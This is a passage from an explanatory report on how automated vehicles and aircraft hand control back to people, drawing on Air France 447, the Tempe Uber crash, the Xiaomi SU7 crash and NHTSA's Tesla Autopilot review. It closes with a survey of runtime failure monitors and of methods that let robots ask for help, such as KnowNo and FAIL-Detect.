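That is a reasonable estimate if the next event resembles the first 200, but not if a stationary car comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes, because the sensors may handle this much less well. The driver may not know that the difference matters. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* identifies over-reliance in two Level 2 crashes in which the car gave no warning.

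Too little trust in the machine also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Automation surprise

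The researchers Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings wrote about automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. It often involves modes, settings that change how a machine responds to the same situation or input. When a driver takes a foot off the accelerator, the car normally slows down, but with cruise control on it holds its speed. If only a small symbol on the dashboard shows the current mode, the driver may act as though the car were in another one.

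This mistake is called mode confusion. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists it as a common problem with Level 2 systems, along with wrong ideas about what the systems can do.

Mode confusion is more likely when the mode changes without a command from the operator. For example, a car might stop steering because the lane markings have faded but continue to control its speed. The driver did not press anything, so they have no particular reason to check the display, and on a straight road the car may take several seconds to drift noticeably.

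Weak feedback can hide the problem for longer. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. An autopilot that holds the wings level against a growing imbalance will keep the flight looking normal until it can't correct any further. The pilot then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of degrading gradually, but an obvious disconnection may not show the operator what has failed.

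### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying. According to the French air accident investigation agency BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which the aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

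The flight computers also switched to a different control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In the A330's normal law, the computers keep the aircraft away from a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The law they switched to, a form of what Airbus calls alternate law, lacked this protection. It also changed how the aircraft rolled in response to the stick, but hardly changed how it pitched.

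| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right seat takes manual control |
| 5 s | A brief stall warning sounds |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning starts |
| 97 s | The captain returns |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying responded quickly, but takeover time alone does not show how well a handover went. The aircraft had rolled by 8.4 degrees in two seconds, and he corrected with large sideways movements of the stick while also pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. BEA investigators thought surprise could explain the first pull but were less sure why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above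 the clouds.

His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The colleague then went back to looking for the fault.

The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit's central display showed no message about it. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, making it harder to notice anything else.

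The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's inputs, also changed mode without a command from either pilot. The bars had been guiding the pilots to hold a cruising altitude, but they disappeared and came back on their own, now guiding the pilots towards a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the new mode. BEA investigators thought that the pilot flying probably followed the bars, which would have made the stall warning seem wrong.

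That warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot referred to it. It stopped when the measured speeds became so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air. After that, lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying then wrongly raised the nose, which silenced it.

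When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and BEA investigators thought it was doubtless already too late to recover. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the time the autopilot disconnected and impact, but the aircraft left its safe flight envelope in less than one minute. Even that was several times longer than a driver gets in most takeover experiments, yet the pilots never worked out that they were in a stall.

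The co-pilots had been discussing the turbulence ahead and had changed course two minutes before the disconnection, so poor vigilance does not explain this accident. The accident does fit Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never done the job by hand, because neither co-pilot had in-flight training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude. It is less clearly a case of faded skills, since the two men may never have had these skills.

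### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

An accident investigation cannot show how often similar crews would make the same mistakes, but an experiment can put many people in the same situation. In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 106 people supervise a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not deal with the obstacle, so the driver had to.

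Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. Attentive supervision worked for most drivers but failed far too often to be relied on as the last safeguard.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers could see the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. On this view, engagement includes understanding, which a camera pointed at the driver's eyes or a sensor in the steering wheel cannot measure directly.

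A driver who expects the car to brake can use up the available time by waiting for it to do so. At 100 km/h, a car needs 129 m to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², and 48 m in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². If the driver starts to worry only when comfortable braking fails to begin, the car will cover the 81 m difference in 2.9 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that nothing has happened, decide that the car is not merely braking late, and press the pedal hard. The average takeover time was barely shorter, at 2.7 seconds, in the earlier experiments, where people usually had a request to prompt them.

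The driver also has to notice that the car is not braking when it should. An approaching obstacle grows in the driver's view whether or not the car is about to brake, so for much of the approach a failure looks like normal operation. In the evidence-accumulation models described earlier, such a driver would need more evidence before acting, or would give the looming obstacle less weight.

The 28% figure comes from a failure that researchers staged on a test track after a run of reliable driving, so it doesn't estimate how often drivers crash on real roads. A test track, like a simulator, may also feel safe. But these drivers had been supervising for only half an hour, whereas an owner may have months of good experience with a car before it fails. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%, which covers only the uncertainty from the sample size.

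Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either avoid relying on the driver or make the driver's role unmistakable. Their experiments with instructions and reminders show how hard it is to make that role unmistakable.

### How far experience, training and monitoring help

Experience helps most when it teaches people where a particular machine fails. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. One driver described seeing a woman waiting at a crossing and correctly predicting that the car would turn towards her when the light changed. This driver had clearly learned to treat an approach that looked correct as a possible error. Another user did not see an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out. Interviews cannot show how often either thing happens.

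General driving experience seems to help less. Azimi and colleagues cite research in which it did little to explain how quickly people took over. The earlier finding that people respond about a second faster at their second takeover also suggests that practice at taking over matters more than years of driving.

Airline training suggests what that practice has to include. All three pilots of Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the accident. In that exercise, the speed readings disagreed without producing the many messages the crew later saw, and the trainees knew roughly which failure to expect. The two co-pilots' stall exercises took place at low altitude and also followed a plan. BEA investigators therefore recommended regular practice in manual flying near and in a stall, including at high altitude. The pilots' earlier exercises had taught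 them to carry out a response once they knew what was wrong, but gave them little practice at working out what was wrong while startled.

Other crews had coped with the same kind of sensor fault without using the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. In the earlier cases known to the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities, no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. This supports the argument in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset as well as a source of error. Training and procedures work partly because people adapt them to unforeseen situations. Bainbridge had made a related point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

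But those good outcomes hid a weakness. The organisations considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed, even though crews were not following it. Until a supervisor improvises badly, a system can look safer than it is because supervisors usually improvise well.

More recent evidence supports driver monitoring. Azimi and colleagues describe earlier research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers, and eye-tracking studies that linked attention to the road with better preparedness. Sun and colleagues report that DeepTake, a model that combines several kinds of data, classified drivers' takeover intention, timing and quality with 83% to 96% accuracy. But high accuracy can be misleading when bad takeovers are rare. If 5% of takeovers are bad, a model that labels every takeover good is 95% accurate but detects none of the bad ones.

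In a 2026 simulator experiment, Azimi and colleagues compared the effects of the driver's mental load and the type of hazard. Each participant faced both a pedestrian and a crash scene under three conditions: no other task, a conversation and a memory task. The researchers recorded how participants controlled the car and measured their heart rate, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain. The type of hazard had the largest effect. Participants made longer and more variable manoeuvres when they faced a pedestrian, and responded faster and more steadily to the crash scene. The extra tasks affected control of the car less, and their effects on the body and brain measurements were less consistent.

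A driver may reasonably take more care around a moving pedestrian, so a longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse. But a system that monitors only the driver would miss the factor that mattered most in this experiment, so judging whether someone is ready also requires information about the situation they will face.

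## What have road crashes shown about late or missing handovers?

People are slow to take over for many reasons, but in some well-documented crashes the car warned them only when little time was left. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. In 2025, a Xiaomi car in China warned its driver two to four seconds before it hit a barrier. In many crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, the hazard was in view for five seconds or more, and the driver did little or nothing until the last second.

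### Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself through Tempe at about 72 km/h, using an automated driving system that Uber was developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence.

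| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
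| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends, alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. Uber could have anticipated the problem, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and it trained its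 operators to look out for jaywalkers.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take control during this time, but the car made no sound to alert her that the delay had started.

Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Uber had also capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. With only 0.2 seconds left, braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

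Removing the delay alone would probably have helped only a little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the pedestrian when the delay began. If it had immediately braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would have hit her at 51 to 56 km/h instead of 63, by a rough calculation. Without those limits, the car might have stopped just in time. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m if the brakes act instantly. The software had also tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting where she was going.

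The operator looked down about six seconds before impact, towards where she had put her phone, and looked up again about one second before impact. According to records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. They measured the lower figure from the end of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a bend rarely look outside their own lane.

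The investigators seem to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. Counting the braking by distance, as in the earlier example, gives the driver about 2.6 seconds after the bend instead of 1.9. That is still not much time, but an attentive operator should have reacted quickly, because Uber required operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

In an ordinary handover about 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. Another three-second response would have been too late even if the final alert had sounded at the start of the one-second delay.

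NTSB investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber's test division had no safety department, and about five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, though their checks had caught 18 people breaking the phone rule in under a year.

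Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and also found that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

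After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept each object's history when its label changed, and put a second person back in the car. In its own simulation, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash without any handover.

### Xiaomi: a one-second takeover

The driver in the Xiaomi crash responded quickly. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 was travelling along an expressway in Anhui province using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that manages speed, lane changes and motorway ramps. Roadworks had blocked the lane and diverted traffic onto the side that normally carries oncoming vehicles. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died, as Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

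Xiaomi published a log of the drive, which CarNewsChina (2025) reproduced. The driver switched the feature on at 22:27:17, at 116 km/h. The car gave a mild distraction warning a minute later and warned the driver to hold the wheel at 22:36:48. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and requested deceleration. The driver took over at 22:44:25.

According to the rest of the log, as Pandayoo reported it, the driver turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%, then to 38% a second later. The impact came between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

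This driver took over in one second, much faster than the 2.7-second average in the takeover experiments, and would have done well in a study that measured only takeover time. Whether harder braking could have prevented the crash depends on the time between takeover and impact, which is vague in the log. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, or four seconds after the warning. If that is right, the barrier was roughly 120 m away when the warning came. A driver who waited one second and then braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped in 97 m.

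If the car hit the barrier only two seconds after the warning, it was about 60 m away when the warning came. It would have needed 65 m to stop even if the driver had braked instantly. The log gives times in whole seconds, so neither distance is exact. Its times also run from the car's warning, but a more useful starting point for judging the driver would be when the barriers or roadworks signs came into view.

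This evidence is weaker than the Tempe data because the company whose product was involved selected and published it. Authorities in Tongling, where the crash happened, set up a special team to investigate. Chinese regulators also moved to finalise stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

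### Autopilot: hazards in plain view

The largest official review of such crashes concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines automatic speed control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside.

Its early findings pointed to a problem with supervision. Fortune (2022) reported that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash. In the crashes with available video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds. Many of them had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required.

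NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes initially alleged to have involved Autopilot. Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the data were inconclusive, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

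For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered equally late.

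NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had satisfied Tesla's monitoring system. That is the most natural explanation for ten seconds without any response, but late braking alone doesn't prove that a driver was looking away. Some drivers with their hands on the wheel may have been watching the hazard and expecting the car to deal with it, like the drivers who crashed in the test-track experiments.

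Another 111 crashes involved a handover that the driver probably didn't know about. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the speed control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Human-factors researchers had warned about this kind of mode confusion. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

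In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision, a weakness the recall was meant to address. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but said it would open another into the recall's effects, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A separate NHTSA investigation into visibility has since grown to cover 3.2 million Teslas, according to Electrek.

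### Who took the blame

A human was often responsible for the car at the moment of these crashes, but that tells us little when the handover came just before impact. The Xiaomi was in manual mode when it hit the barrier because the driver had taken over one to three seconds earlier. Autopilot had typically been off for less than a second. Assigning responsibility to whoever had control at impact would put nearly all of it on the people who received the latest handovers.

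Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447, in which news coverage focused more on the operators than on the systems that had confused them.

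Certification can make this worse. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If an accident results from how the pilot and the automation interact, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. The same could happen with a car that gives its fallback user exactly the required number of seconds to take over.

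Elish applies the idea to Tempe. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator could face charges. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so the criminal penalty fell on the person nearest the crash, as one would expect from Elish's argument.

The Tempe crash is weak support for the stronger claim that such people have little real control. The operator was breaking a rule she knew, on a lit road with a clear view. If she had been watching, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so it would be misleading to call her a scapegoat.

 

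The operator was also the last of several safeguards, and Uber had removed or weakened the others. It had taken away the second operator, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and left her unsupervised with software that would not warn her in time. She deserved some of the blame she received, but Uber was also to blame.

In August 2025 a Miami jury divided the blame differently, holding Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee had driven a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the United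 States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

The jury still put most of the responsibility on McGee, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses. So the verdict shows only that a manufacturer can share the blame with a driver. It doesn't refute Elish, whose claim is more about public perceptions of blame than legal liability. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a much-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. The Benavides jury decided more than six years after the crash, with evidence from inside Tesla.

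Manufacturers reply that they told drivers to stay attentive. When Tesla released Autosteer in 2015, Elon Musk said drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and could not give up responsibility, in remarks that Elish quotes. After the Benavides verdict, Tesla's lawyers argued that carmakers cannot be held responsible for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The argument has some force in McGee's case, because searching the floor for a phone at 100 km/h is obviously dangerous in any car.

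The argument that drivers were told to pay attention is less convincing as a general defence. A manufacturer that knows many drivers will stop watching the road can design for that, but NHTSA found that Tesla monitored drivers weakly and was unusually permissive about where and how they could use its system. The investigators also thought the name Autopilot led people to trust the system too much. And telling drivers to pay attention doesn't give them more time to react when a warning comes too late, which may have been the problem in the Xiaomi crash.

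Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and other industry groups filed a brief in July objecting to the size of the punitive damages and to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

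### What crash records leave out

These cases cannot show how often handovers succeed, because successful ones rarely leave a record. Suppose drivers met 100,000 hazards their cars could not handle and took over in time in all but 100. The crash files would contain only the 100 failures, most with late braking, even though 99.9% of the takeovers had worked. If 10,000 had failed, the files would contain more crashes but show much the same pattern. NHTSA's finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all therefore applies to drivers who crashed, not to all drivers.

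The number of crashes is uncertain. The data Tesla receives automatically is mostly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or a missing phone signal can also prevent Tesla from receiving data about severe crashes. But most of the other carmakers NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may have learned of some that its competitors would have missed. NHTSA therefore did not base its conclusion on a simple comparison of crash counts. It also looked at whether attentive drivers could have avoided the crashes.

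Investigators can overestimate how long a driver had to react, because they know where the hazard was and can search the video for the moment it appeared. The driver had to pick it out from everything else on the road and realise that the car would not respond. A hazard that was visible for eight seconds may have been recognisable as a problem for only three or four.

These cases are also a narrow selection. All of them had a person at the wheel, unlike the 2023 crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, where the car's behaviour after the collision became the issue. Investigators examined the Tempe crash because someone died, and Autopilot because of a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. The successful handover 19 minutes before the Tempe crash is on record only because investigators had data for the whole trip.

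## How can a machine tell in time that it needs help?

A vehicle can request a takeover only after it has detected a problem. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after its sensors had first picked up the pedestrian. Engineers try to shorten such delays with runtime monitors, which are separate checks that run while the machine operates. A monitor can look for a broken component, the approaching edge of the ODD, an input unlike the training data, or a plan that is going wrong.

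### Four kinds of trouble

Broken components are usually the easiest to detect. A computer can test its own memory and send a regular signal to a second computer, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. A sensor that sends plausible but wrong readings is harder to catch, so engineers install duplicates. If two sensors disagree, one is wrong, but the computer can't tell which. With three, it can go with the majority. That fails when the same cause affects several sensors. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three speed probes in the same way, the computer accepts the two bad readings and rejects the good one.

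The system detects the edge of the ODD by comparing its position with a map and its weather readings with a list of limits. It can also calculate some limits, such as maximum speed. The car in the earlier example needed 260 m to stop from 130 km/h, including the distance it travelled during a 2.7-second response. If fog cuts its sensor range to 150 m, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 92 km/h, so slowing down may make a handover unnecessary. These checks work only for conditions that engineers have listed and the car can measure.

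Nobody can list every unfamiliar input, so monitors use statistical scores. A distance score measures how far the current scene, reduced to a list of numbers, lies from scenes recorded in normal operation. An uncertainty score might measure how much the outputs of several separately trained copies of a network differ for the same scene. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. But these scores measure how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous, so a monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless hot-air balloon above the motorway and miss the deadly threat of an ordinary car turning across the lane.

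A machine can detect that its plan is failing by comparing what it predicted with what happened. If a car commands braking at 4 m/s² and measures only 1.5 m/s², the road is probably slippery or the brakes are faulty. In the Tempe crash, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still. Checking that prediction against her next few positions could have exposed the error.

A plan can fail even if the car is safe at every moment, as when it drives past its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers injected faulty high-level commands that conventional safety checks did not detect. A monitor that predicted each command's outcome before the car carried it out increased the share of successful missions.

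### A fast check and a slow one

A check that runs many times a second is often too crude to decide what to do, and one that can assess the situation may take several seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) combine the two kinds of check in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. They tested the design mainly on a drone that had to land at a chosen site.

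1. Before deployment, engineers collect observations from trouble-free operation. A small language model turns a text description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together.
2. In flight, the system embeds the current scene, e, and compares it with the stored scenes, eᵢ. The simplest anomaly score is s = −max (eᵢ·e)/(|eᵢ||e|), the negative of the highest cosine similarity. A scene identical to a stored one scores −1.
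3. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the normal scenes stay below. About 5% of normal scenes will therefore trigger false alarms by design.
4. The alarm starts a larger language model, which reads the description and chooses either to carry on or to use a fallback, such as another landing site.
5. While the larger model runs, the drone follows a path that keeps the available fallbacks within reach. The planned paths to all of them must be identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest delay the design allows for. This generally makes the drone slow down.
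6. When the answer arrives, the drone resumes its task or heads for the chosen fallback.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept a fallback available but did not account for the larger model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning an escape only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

The 100% figure measures only whether the drone could get wherever the larger model sent it, not whether the choice was right. In a separate text-only test with air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

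The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the slow answer. When Sinha and colleagues timed real queries from the drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 m/s, but a car at 130 km/h would travel 112 m in 3.1 seconds and 682 m in 18.9. Newer models may well answer faster, but the safety argument depends on a firm upper limit on the delay, and the researchers leave open what the robot should do if the limit passes without an answer.

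The fast check took about a twentieth of a second, including object detection. The researchers also tried it on simulated driving scenes based on known failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. With embeddings from Mistral, a mid-sized language model, the check detected 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, assuming a perfect list of the objects in each scene. A version that worked directly from camera images detected 86%, also with 5% false alarms. But when its stored scenes came only from other routes, false alarms rose to 57%, because small visual differences on a new street counted as anomalies.

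### Failure detectors for robot arms

Robot arms suit research on failure detection because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and researchers can repeat it many times. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts. Its best method for scoring observations trains a network to convert normal ones into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unusual observations tend to end up far from the centre, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. The alarm threshold changes during the task, so a score that is normal while the gripper closes can trigger an alarm later.

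With the best scoring method chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. These averages slightly overstate the accuracy a user would get, because a user would have to pick a scoring method beforehand. Each check took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 possible plans and checks whether they fit the previous ones.

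Unfamiliar conditions were a problem here too. In some tests on real robots, such as folding a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, thresholds set under normal conditions flagged almost every attempt, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures.

The failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) works with robot models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It uses the model's internal signals and learns from both successes and failures. On simulated tasks left out of its training, it reached an average AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Running the detector adds less than a millisecond.

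Both detectors often raise the alarm when something visibly goes wrong, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. *SAFE* reports some alarms before a human observer would have stepped in. Even a late alarm can help a robot arm, because it can stop and try again, but a car may already have hit something by then.

### How a robot can know when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that makes a robot ask for help when more than one action seems plausible. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

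Those probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns them into a set of actions with a known error rate. Researchers first collect N calibration scenarios and label the correct action in each. They then calculate a score for each scenario,

κ = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct action).

They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scenario, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, the robot asks a person.

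With 400 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.15, q is the 341st smallest score. If this score is 0.8, an action needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, the robot asks. If it gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

The method works because the new scenario's score is equally likely to land in any of 401 positions among the calibration scores, if the scenario comes from the same source as the calibration scenarios. The chance that it is one of the 341 smallest is 341/401, just over 85%, and in that case the correct action is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In one comparison for a kitchen robot, a system using GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, and one using Google's PaLM 2 in 67%.

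The robot is guaranteed to complete at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks, averaged over scenarios like those used for calibration. An unlucky calibration sample could weaken this guarantee, so Ren and colleagues make the threshold strict enough that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration samples. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct action at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

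It also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption mattered in the kitchen tests, where the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. In a food-sorting experiment with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. To reach 74%, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

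For a car, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, because the dangerous ones are often new. A high average success rate can also hide a rare type of scene in which the method nearly always fails. And a robot that asks for help with a bowl on a counter can wait for an answer, while a moving car may have to act before anyone responds.

FAIL-Detect and SAFE use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. They calibrate on successful attempts and set the threshold so that at most a share α of similar successful attempts will trigger an alarm. This does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses.

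### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones, and that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. A million situations will include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor will detect 99 of them. It will also raise false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless situations. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

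99/(99 + 9,999) = 0.98%.

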